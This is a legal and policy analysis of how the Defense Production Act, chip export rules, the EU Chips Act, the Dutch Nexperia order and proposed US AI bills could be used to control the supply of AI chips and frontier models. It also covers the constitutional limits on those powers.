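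- gave public notice for at least 15 days, so that American buyers could ask about the chips;
- gave preference to any American buyer who requested any quantity on the terms offered and took "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days;
- had no current backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- could not reasonably foresee that the export would cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, over the next 12 months;
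- was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

Under the bill, a single request from an American buyer is enough to create a backlog if the seller cannot fill it within standard lead times and there is a purchase order, a contract or a formal request stating quantity, price and delivery time. A competitor could therefore try to block an export by requesting chips it did not want. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules for bad-faith bids on the advertised chips, but it has no express rule for bad-faith requests that add to a backlog.

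The bill also does not let federal officials "allocate, prioritize, or otherwise select" among American buyers. If two buyers want the last 5,000 chips, the chipmaker chooses between them, whereas the government could make that choice through an allocation order under the Defense Production Act. The restriction protects against favoritism, but it weakens Moolenaar's argument about startups and universities. A startup would get ahead of a Chinese buyer but not Microsoft, and it would have to pay whatever the Chinese buyer had been willing to pay.

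### The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. Its main purpose was to loosen export controls. Officials had presumed that they would deny licenses to send chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under the new rule they consider these applications case by case, provided that the applicant makes a series of certifications. Three of them protect American supply:

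- Exports under the license must not delay "any existing or new orders" for any of the company's advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times.
- Production for China must not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
- The total computing power of the chips exported to China and Macau must not exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received in the same product since it went on sale.

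The applicant must provide supporting data, which the bureau says it will routinely check. The other certifications cover matters such as security at the Chinese data center, screening of its customers and independent testing of the chips in the United States. If an applicant neither makes the certifications nor commits to making them before export, officials apply the old presumption of denial. They can still turn down an applicant that makes them all.

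The 50 percent cap is generous because it counts all American sales of a chip since its launch. As American buyers move to newer chips, a company can keep exporting an old model against sales it made years earlier. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) says the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

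The condition on factory capacity could be much stricter. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so capacity used for one could often serve the other. If TSMC's lines are full and American customers are waiting for Blackwell chips, an exporter would struggle to certify that making a new batch of H200s for China diverts no capacity. It could more easily sell H200s it already had in stock.

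### Which chips the two tests cover

Both texts measure a chip partly by its "total processing performance," which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The January rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The GAIN AI Act has no upper limit. It covers data center chips that score at least 4,800, some smaller chips with high performance for their area, and any data center chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second.

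These figures use the manufacturers' published specifications:

| Chip | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | GAIN AI Act | January 2026 rule, for exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Covered because of its memory | Case by case, with certification |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Covered | Case by case, with certification |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Covered | Case by case, with certification |
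| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Covered | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls just under the January rule's performance limit. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits on exports to China, but the GAIN AI Act would cover it because of its fast memory.

### A late American order and a Chinese buyer

Suppose an American chipmaker has 50,000 accelerators similar to the H200 in its warehouse, and a Chinese cloud company wants to buy all of them. The chipmaker has already shipped 400,000 of this model to American customers and 120,000 to China. It also owes an American startup servers containing 2,000 of these chips, but that order is three months late because the servers' power supplies are out of stock.

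Under the GAIN AI Act, the startup's order counts as a backlog, so the chipmaker cannot apply to export anything, even though the Chinese sale did not cause the delay. Suppose the startup agrees to take its 2,000 chips in a different server. The chipmaker must then advertise the other 48,000 for at least 15 days. If a university asks for 5,000 on the last day, it has another 15 business days to take material steps toward buying them, which brings the total to about five weeks. After the university completes the purchase, the chipmaker can apply to export the remaining 43,000 if it does not foresee a new backlog within a year.

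Under the January rule, the startup's late order would not stop the export, because sending chips to China does not delay the power supplies. The cap is half of 400,000, or 200,000 chips. The chipmaker has used 120,000 of that, so it has room for all 50,000. The chips already exist, so the sale takes up no factory capacity, and the chipmaker does not have to advertise them.

The January rule would still protect the university if it ordered its 5,000 chips before the shipment left. If the chipmaker could fill that order on time only from the warehouse, it would have to hold back 5,000 chips, even if it already had a license. But the university would have to know by then that it wanted the chips, because the rule doesn't provide for American buyers to be notified of the Chinese sale.

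Neither test would help an American customer waiting behind a buyer in France, because the January conditions apply only to exports to China and Macau, and the GAIN AI Act applies only to countries of concern. A priority-rated order under the Defense Production Act would put the American buyer ahead of both the French and the Chinese customer, but the order has to support a national defense program.

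### Supporters, chipmakers and cloud companies

*The GAIN AI Act in Context*, published by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, describes the bill's aim as relieving domestic shortages and unequal access to chips. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill tried to "solve a problem that does not exist."

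If Nvidia was right, most of the certification would have required little more than paperwork and a few weeks' delay. The backlog condition would have been harder to meet, because a company with thousands of American customers will almost always be late on some orders. Under the bill, an exporter's forecast must also take account of its statements to investors. In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Nvidia's investors that "cloud GPUs are sold out." After a statement like that, a company would struggle to certify that it foresees no American backlog. For the most popular chips, the bill could have worked as a near-ban on exports to China, which some of its supporters would have welcomed.

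Critics thought the United States would lose more than it gained from the GAIN AI Act. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the bill would hurt American chipmakers abroad without making the country safer, and Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* reaches a similar conclusion. The American Action Forum warns that cutting chipmakers off from profitable markets would slow American innovation and help foreign competitors. The Trump administration makes a related argument for exporting the H200. Khawam recounts that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

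Chipmakers would lose little revenue in the short run, because the backlog condition applies when American customers are waiting, and a chipmaker in that position can usually sell the same chips at home. The more serious long-term risk is that Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will write their software for Huawei's chips and may not return to Nvidia when supply improves.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill. Both companies buy enormous numbers of accelerators and would move ahead of Chinese competitors in the queue. They would also benefit from an exemption for "trusted United States persons," which would let approved American companies send chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States and meet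 security and ownership rules. The bill does not require American buyers to use the chips at home, so a cloud company could claim priority over a Chinese buyer and install the chips in Malaysia. The January rule, by contrast, protects only customers who will use the chips in the United States.

### What became of the American proposals

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its defense bill, but the House version of the defense bill left it out. Congress dropped it from the final bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Khawam. AIP's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act* (2025) lists no action on the standalone House bill after its introduction. BillTrack50's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) shows the standalone Senate bill still in committee.

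A newer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), addresses the same concern. As introduced that December, it would require the Commerce Department itself to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before approving a license, that the export would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans. The department would also have to certify that major components such as high-bandwidth memory were plentiful enough to meet "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers. It could not truthfully make the bill's certification in a tight market. The January rule limits the memory bandwidth of the chips but does not require exporters to certify anything about the memory supply, although a memory shortage can delay accelerator production as much as a shortage of factory capacity can.

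The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January 2026. It focuses on congressional review and bans sales of the most powerful chips outright. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report of December 9, says negotiators put the act into the fiscal 2027 defense bill, on which both chambers still had to vote.

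The Commerce Department has meanwhile tightened its controls on where chips go. A rule announced in November 2026 restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026). These changes target Chinese access to chips through other countries rather than American shortages.

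There is little evidence yet of how well the January supply conditions work. Few exports competed with American demand in the rule's first weeks, because U.S. licensing terms delayed H200 shipments and Beijing told Chinese companies to pause their orders.

### The crisis stage of the EU Chips Act

The European Union's *Chips Act* (Regulation 2023/1781) mainly supports chip research and factories. European governments also wanted emergency powers after the chip shortage of 2021, so the regulation lets the European Commission issue priority-rated orders, a term borrowed from the American system, but only during a "crisis stage."

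The crisis stage has two conditions. Serious disruptions to supply or trade must cause significant shortages of chips or the materials needed to make them, and those shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products badly enough to seriously harm critical sectors. The regulation's list of critical sectors includes energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure and defense. If the Commission finds strong enough evidence, it consults a board of national officials and can then propose activation to the Council, which is made up of the member states' ministers. The Council decides by qualified majority and sets a period of up to 12 months, which it can extend.

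Once the crisis stage begins, the Commission can require companies in the chip supply chain to report their production capacity and any disruptions they face. It may ask only for what it needs to understand the crisis or choose a response. A European company that receives a similar request from a foreign government must tell the Commission, so that the Commission can ask for the same information. The Commission would presumably have wanted the information that the US Commerce Department requested in its 2021 chip survey.

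The Commission can also require some companies to accept orders for scarce products and fill them before other work, at a fair and reasonable price. This power covers plants with a special status under the regulation, which brings benefits such as faster permits, and other chipmakers that agreed to such orders when they took public money. In August 2024, for example, the Commission approved €5 billion in German aid for a factory that TSMC is building in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The companies agreed to accept priority orders as part of the deal.

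A chipmaker in Europe must tell the Commission if a foreign government imposes a priority order on it. If that order would seriously affect a critical sector, the Commission can impose its own order on the chipmaker. A European company could then face competing demands from Washington and Brussels, although American ratings have no legal force abroad.

A company can ask the Commission to review a priority-rated order if it lacks the capability or capacity to fill the order even when giving it priority, or if accepting would place an unreasonable economic burden on it and cause particular hardship. American suppliers have no general hardship exception, but unlike European ones, they can refuse an order if the buyer will not accept their usual terms. A European company that breaks a private contract to comply with a priority-rated order is not liable to the customer if the breach was strictly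 necessary. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives American companies similar protection.

The Commission can fine a company up to €300,000 for withholding information or giving misleading answers, intentionally or through gross negligence. For failing to prioritize an order, it can charge up to 1.5 percent of the company's daily turnover for each working day the company fails to comply. A chipmaker with annual sales of €5 billion takes in about €13.7 million a day, so it could owe up to about €205,000 per working day. The maximum fine under the American statute is $10,000, though that law also provides for prison.

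The Council is not known to have activated the crisis stage. Even if it did, the Commission could do little about a shortage of AI accelerators. No factory in Europe makes the most advanced AI processors, and TSMC designed the Dresden plant for older kinds of chips, used mostly in cars and industrial equipment. The Commission could buy chips jointly on behalf of member states or require European companies to fill certain orders first, but it could not make TSMC's factories in Taiwan prioritize European orders.

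On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), which would repeal and replace the 2023 regulation. The crisis powers would survive only as far as the new law restated them. The 2023 rules remain in force until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### The Dutch order to Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundreds in each vehicle. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. Nexperia makes silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but has sent about 70 percent of its European output to China for packaging into finished chips.

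On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used. He cited serious failings in how Nexperia's managers ran it and feared that Europe could lose the company's technology and production. For up to a year, Nexperia and its subsidiaries could not change their assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without his approval. He could also block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future in Europe. The order allowed ordinary production to continue and did not require Nexperia to sell chips to anyone.

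The next day, Nexperia's European managers asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, to intervene. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech, and later gave an independent administrator control of almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. The judges were concerned about Zhang's conflicts of interest, including large orders that Nexperia had placed with another company he owned. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia was to avoid US trade restrictions on Wingtech. Karremans said he had acted without American pressure.

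On October 4, China banned exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged there. Within weeks, Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and other carmakers warned that they were running out of parts. Karremans's order, which was intended to keep chips available in Europe, had helped cause a shortage. It was probably not the only cause, since the United States had extended its restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiaries the day before he issued it.

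The United States suspended that extension after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, and China began to allow exports again. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 but did not withdraw it, calling the suspension a goodwill gesture after constructive talks with Chinese officials. The order was due to end after a year, so it expired in September 2026 unless the government extended it.

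Nexperia remained split after the order was suspended. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant in late October, saying the plant had not met payment terms, and the Chinese managers looked for wafers elsewhere. The court's measures were separate from the minister's order and stayed in place. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended. That case is about whether he ran Nexperia properly, so it does not settle whether Karremans could lawfully use the Goods Availability Act as he did.

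The EU Chips Act would have done little to help the Dutch minister. On September 30 he was worried about what Nexperia's owner might do in future, but the Act's crisis stage requires a shortage that is already doing serious harm. Even after the shortage began, a priority-rated order could not have made China release the finished chips.

### How these powers compare with the Defense Production Act

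| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | An order that promotes the national defense, with extra findings for controlling a civilian market | Suppliers in the United States | Payment on normal terms for rated orders |
| January 2026 export rule | An application to sell certain chips to China | The exporter | Possible permission to export |
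| EU Chips Act | A severe shortage and a vote of the Council | Mainly chipmakers that accepted public support or special status | A fair and reasonable price |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act, as used for Nexperia | The minister's judgment that goods might be unavailable in an emergency | The company named in the order | No payment, because the state bought nothing |

An American official can place a rated order without showing that anything is scarce. European governments first have to agree that a serious shortage exists, so they are likely to act later. The Dutch minister needed neither a shortage nor other countries' votes to obtain a veto over a company's investments and management. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president change the order of a company's deliveries, but it gives the president no general veto of that kind.

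None of these laws makes the government pay a company for the better deal it had to turn down. The European approach is easier to justify on this point, because most of the companies that could receive an order accepted that possibility in exchange for a benefit. American suppliers must accept rated orders whether or not they have ever taken public money. An exporter that loses a Chinese sale would have trouble claiming that the government took its property, because it keeps the chips and can sell them elsewhere. Wingtech, by contrast, lost control of a whole company and has threatened to seek damages from the Netherlands through international arbitration.

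A company that receives a European priority-rated order can challenge it in the EU's courts, which can also cancel, reduce or increase a penalty. Dutch administrative law lets a company file an objection with the ministry and then go to court. An American supplier can ask a federal court to decide whether an order goes beyond what the Defense Production Act allows. It is much less likely to overturn an export decision, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, though constitutional claims remain possible. A license condition is therefore safer than a rated order for a government that wants domestic buyers served first and expects a lawsuit, as long as the company wants to export.

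## Bills to narrow the Act or to regulate AI directly

Congress could settle many of these disputes by rewriting the Defense Production Act, or avoid some of them by passing a separate law on AI. Members proposed both in 2026. The main bill to rewrite the Act won unanimous support in committee, but it would leave most of the AI uses described so far legally possible.

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

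Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) with two other Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved an amended version 41–0 on April 15. It would renew the Act's expiring powers until September 30, 2031.

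The bill then stalled. In June Davidson offered its text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The proposal had not become law by early December.

Its best-known change is a new emergency condition. The Congressional Research Service says the president could use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services. But the bill adds this condition only to section 101(b), which applies when the president uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He would also still have to make the existing findings about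 scarcity and hardship.

Ordinary priority-rated orders rest on section 101(a), to which the bill adds no emergency condition. On the broader reading, the hundreds of thousands of rated orders that the Pentagon places each year would require a declared emergency. It is hard to believe that 41 committee members would have agreed to that without dissent.

The bill would make one change to section 101(a), which lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate supplies as he deems "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense. It would delete "or appropriate." A company could then argue that an order was useful but not necessary. But the president would still be the one who "deems" it necessary, so a judge might not examine his reasons much more closely than before.

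### The time limit and the problem of standing emergencies

Under the bill, the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for no more than a year. He could extend this by up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that the extension was essential to meet defense requirements, and he could not delegate that decision. If he began rationing AI chips on January 1, 2027, he would have to stop by the end of the year, or by late June 2028 with an extension. The bill does not specify how soon he could start again.

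The emergency condition would probably restrain a president less than the time limit. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and presidents have renewed one about Iran every year since 1979. In August 2023 President Biden declared another over China's progress in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and used it to restrict American investment there. A president who wanted to ration chips could cite an emergency like that one or declare a new one the same day. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

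The bill requires the president to use the powers "to address" the emergency, so an old declaration on an unrelated subject should not be enough. But experience with Title III suggests that presidents have little difficulty meeting such conditions. That title lets them waive several requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. The Congressional Research Service finds that they have done so "with some regularity," including in a series of energy determinations in April 2026. The bill would abolish the Title III waiver, so its reliance on emergency declarations in Title I is a little surprising.

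Section 101(b) would still refer only to a "material," so the bill does not settle whether the president needs findings, or an emergency, as the bill would newly require, to ration cloud capacity. The bill would also delete the opening words of section 101(c), which let the president use the energy power "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act. If he then used that power to send fuel or electricity to data centers, as Jamie Baker suggested, he might have to comply with section 101(b) too.

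### Provisions that would widen the Act

Davidson's bill narrows some powers but expands others. One clause would let agencies with delegated Title I authority "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up procurement of critical technologies. The bill borrows its definition of critical technologies from the law on foreign takeovers. That definition relies heavily on export control lists, so advanced AI chips would qualify, but an AI model might not.

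The bill does not specify which regulations are "relevant." An agency could argue that they include the Commerce Department's rules on when a supplier may refuse a rated order. Commerce can already direct a company to accept an order that those rules would otherwise let it refuse. The new clause would give that practice a firmer statutory basis, and the Pentagon might claim the power to waive the rules itself.

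A similar clause would let the president waive regulations to speed up permits for infrastructure, such as a chip factory, needed to produce critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not specify which permitting requirements he could waive.

The bill would also make it easier to spend large sums under Title III. Suppose the government wanted to commit $500 million to buying chips from a new American packaging plant. Today Congress would have to pass a law authorizing that amount, unless the president used the waiver. Under the bill, the Treasury Secretary, who would manage the Defense Production Act Fund, would only have to notify two congressional committees. If the government wanted shares in the company instead, its stake would have to stay below 15 percent, and it would have to show that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable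 terms.

The bill would also add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense. It would raise the maximum fine for violating Title I or refusing a lawful demand for information from $10,000 to $100,000, which would still be trivial for a large AI developer.

### A stronger committee, and a place for AI on it

Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials, in 2009 to coordinate use of the Act. The committee now mainly reports on Title I. The bill would make the national security adviser its nonvoting chair and the White House budget director its executive director, a post that no president has filled. It would also transfer many Title III decisions from the president to the committee's members.

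Agencies would have to give the committee an annual strategy and a list of all their actions under Titles I and III, including every priority rating. A public website would describe awards and any ratings they carried. A searchable list could show whether any agency has rated an order specifically for AI computing capacity, at least for contracts the government signs directly. Compiling the list would take a lot of work because the Pentagon rates almost everything it can.

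A new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would study how new technologies affect national defense and how agencies and industry could use them to fill supply gaps. It would define the technologies it covers after considering AI and robotics, semiconductors, biotechnology and several other fields. It would have no power over AI companies, but its reports could influence which orders agencies thought necessary. The reports would also help guide a revived National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of private experts who volunteer to work for the government in an emergency. The government cannot use Title I to conscript AI engineers, but it could recruit some through the reserve, and they would have a right to return to their old jobs afterwards.

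### What the bill would do to the information power

The bill would also change section 705, the basis for the 2023 reporting requirement. The Congressional Research Service mentions a higher fine and a ban on collecting sensitive personal information, but two wording changes could matter more.

Section 705 now lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the Act. The bill would limit this to information that is "necessary." The section also lets him obtain information "in order to perform" studies of the industrial base. Under the bill, the information would have to be "essential to perform" them. Both changes would give a company that refused to answer more grounds to challenge the demand, and a judge less reason to defer to the president. The emergency condition would not apply to section 705, so the Commerce Department could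 still send out surveys in ordinary times.

The ban on sensitive personal information would have made little difference to the January 2024 survey, which covered models and computing clusters. But the ban could prevent officials from demanding users' chatbot conversations to see how people misuse the chatbot.

### How the 2023 and 2026 cases would change

Part of Biden's order could survive. The questions about computing clusters, already the easiest to defend, would probably meet the stricter wording. Commerce would find it harder to call the results of biological weapons tests "essential" to a study of industry. The new reference to public health preparedness would help the government's case a little, but the change to section 705 would probably hurt it more.

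The Pentagon could still place a rated order for 20,000 accelerators without a declared emergency. If Commerce reserved chips for universities and small companies across the whole market, it might need a declared emergency and would have to stop within 18 months. That may not give a research program enough time to train several models, but the reservation could still disrupt the cloud companies' plans.

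The threat to Anthropic would also remain possible. The government could still require a capable company to accept a contract, and could attach conditions when it allocated services. Anthropic would have a somewhat better argument that an order was not "necessary," since Hegseth had told it he had many other vendors. But if Claude counted as a critical technology, the Pentagon might try to waive the rules that let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its usual terms.

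Davidson's bill leaves unclear whether "capable" covers a product that a company has never made, and whether officials can remove a software company's usage restrictions. The committee approved the bill seven weeks after Hegseth's threat, so its members had time to address both questions. Congress could use a single sentence in section 101(a) to provide the clear authorization that Baker thought was missing, or to prohibit such orders.

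The bill would also give the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over civil actions challenging the use of the Act. That court deferred much more to the Pentagon over Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation than the trial judge in California did. If the government sued to enforce an order, a company could presumably still defend itself in a trial court, but it would first have to disobey the order.

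### When the Act currently expires

Congress let most of the Act lapse for several weeks in 2025 and has since kept it in force with short extensions. The current expiry date appears to be December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of August 2, replaced September 30 with December 11 in section 717(a), the sunset clause. Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the Senate passed the stopgap funding law 90–6 on August 8, the House passed it 370–48 on September 1, and President Trump signed it the next day.

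The clause very likely became law unchanged. Smith's summary of the signed law does not mention the Act, but it lists other extensions from the same part of the draft, with the same December date. The administration was also still using the Act in October.

Congress does not appear to have enacted a later extension. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced another stopgap on December 8. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would fund most agencies until March 19, 2027. Funding agencies does not by itself extend the Act, because the Act sets its own expiration date. Unless Congress also changes that date, agencies will lose the power to rate new contracts after December 11, although the Act's permanent sections will remain in force.

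### Three proposals for direct authority over AI

By early December, members of Congress had also made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

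Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also ran the January 2024 survey. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the Defense Production Act.

| Law or proposal | How officials learn about a model | Power to stop a release | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Mandatory reports and surveys | None expressly | Companies must fill priority orders |
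| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations | Can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Can block dangerous models | Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three proposals include a power to block a dangerous model, which section 4.2 of Biden's order lacked. Under Schiff's proposal, a developer could not release an advanced model until officials approved it.

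The evaluations could also produce better information than section 705 surveys, because a government evaluator working inside a company could see what the company's answers had left out. But they would be much more intrusive than a quarterly questionnaire, and would make the security of the government's files and staff more important.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could conflict with section 707, the Defense Production Act's liability shield. If the Pentagon compelled a developer to supply a model that then damaged someone's computer network, the network's owner could cite the new liability rule and the developer could cite section 707. Congress could avoid the conflict by specifying which law prevails.

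None of these powers would have given Hegseth what he wanted from Anthropic, because he was trying to use a model and the proposals are meant to stop dangerous models. Even if Congress passed one of the proposals, the government would still need the Defense Production Act or an ordinary contract to secure AI for the military.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments instead. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on September 29, 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the accord is not limited to systems smarter than people.

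Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors will check.

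The accord may achieve some things faster than a statute. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take 18 months to start, while the six companies have about three months from signing to hire their auditors. Outside auditors could also learn more than officials did from companies' own accounts of their tests in 2024. But the companies have only promised to comply, so missing the deadline would not break the law. The next president could also drop the accord.

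Companies may still feel pressure to keep a voluntary promise, especially after Hegseth threatened Anthropic. That pressure depends on the administration's priorities, which may not always include audits. If the companies later wanted to agree among themselves on limits to their models, section 708 of the Act could protect them from antitrust claims, provided officials followed its procedure.

### A flexible statute or a specific one

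Supporters of a flexible emergency statute can point out that nobody in Congress planned for a shortage of ventilators or baby formula, yet the president could respond to both because the Act does not list the products it covers. AI changes faster than either product, so a law that named particular chips or models would soon need revision. Legislation is also slow. Biden's Commerce Department sent out its AI survey 88 days after he signed his order, while Congress has debated AI bills for years without enacting any of these three proposals.

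The sunset is supposed to keep such a broad law under control by making Congress renew it regularly, but recent practice makes that check less reassuring. The August draft changed one date in the Act and none of its powers, and it was part of a bill that members had to pass to keep the government open. H.R. 7688 would give Congress more information about how agencies use the Act but would also put off the next renewal for five years.

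Grabow argues that the Act has already turned from a law for mobilizing industry in wartime into a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention." On that view, the Act's powers are too vague, and stretching them to cover AI safety would make the problem worse. A specific law could specify which models it covers, what tests they must pass, who sees the results and how a company can appeal. It would also last longer than Biden's reporting duty, which Trump ended without needing Congress.

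The case for a specific law is much stronger for model safety than for supply. The Act gives officials no clear power to act on a dangerous test result, and a developer should not have to guess whether a survey is really a safety rule. For supply, the Act's flexibility makes it more useful than a specific law, since the government cannot know in advance which chip, part or service it will need. Congress could keep the Act for supply and still pass one of the AI bills.

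A law written specifically for AI could also be misused. If Commerce had held the power to approve new models in February 2026, the administration could have threatened to withhold approval of Anthropic's next model until the company dropped its restrictions on military use. That threat would probably have put more pressure on Anthropic than an untested reading of the Defense Production Act. The approval standard would need to be narrow enough for a judge to tell whether the government was withholding approval for safety reasons or to gain leverage.

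## Constitutional and judicial limits that apply across the cases

Unless Congress rewrites the Defense Production Act, judges will decide what a president can do with it. They would apply general doctrines about statutes, speech, property and access to the courts, and the results would depend heavily on what the government required. Three examples cover most of the range of possible requirements: a duty to report on large AI models, like the one President Biden imposed; a priority-rated order for computing capacity; and an order to retrain a model without some of its safeguards.

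Two rulings in 2026 give some idea of how judges would approach these limits. In February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had based on an emergency economic statute. In August a federal judge in California upheld an order under the Defense Production Act.

### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, judges consider how much power the government claims, whether anyone has used the statute that way before, and the economic and political stakes. If the power is extraordinary, the government needs "clear congressional authorization." In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it force a nationwide shift away from coal.

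On February 20, 2026, four days before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and Trump had used it to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. The government collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

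The six justices in the majority agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, stressed that no president had used the law for tariffs in almost 50 years and that the stakes were far larger than in any earlier case. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. She paired the law's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction, counted 99 possible powers, and noted that none of the 98 other than regulating imports raised revenue.

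Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented. He pointed out that a court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariffs under an earlier law with the same wording. He also thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

Even the justices who applied the doctrine disagreed about its purpose. Gorsuch sees it as a safeguard against presidents taking over Congress's lawmaking power, while Barrett sees it as a way to find the most natural reading of a statute and would accept less obvious clues that Congress meant to grant a power.

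The Court also left open whether national security weakens the doctrine. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He also rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, but he did not say whether an exception might cover other foreign affairs powers. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine in foreign policy or national security cases, and Kagan and the justices who joined her did not need to decide the question.

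It is unclear whether the dissenters' exception would cover an order to an American AI company. Kavanaugh relied partly on a long tradition of giving presidents more freedom in foreign affairs than in domestic ones, and he noted that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. The government would describe its order as a matter of military supply, while the company would call it domestic regulation of a domestic business, as the steel companies might have done.

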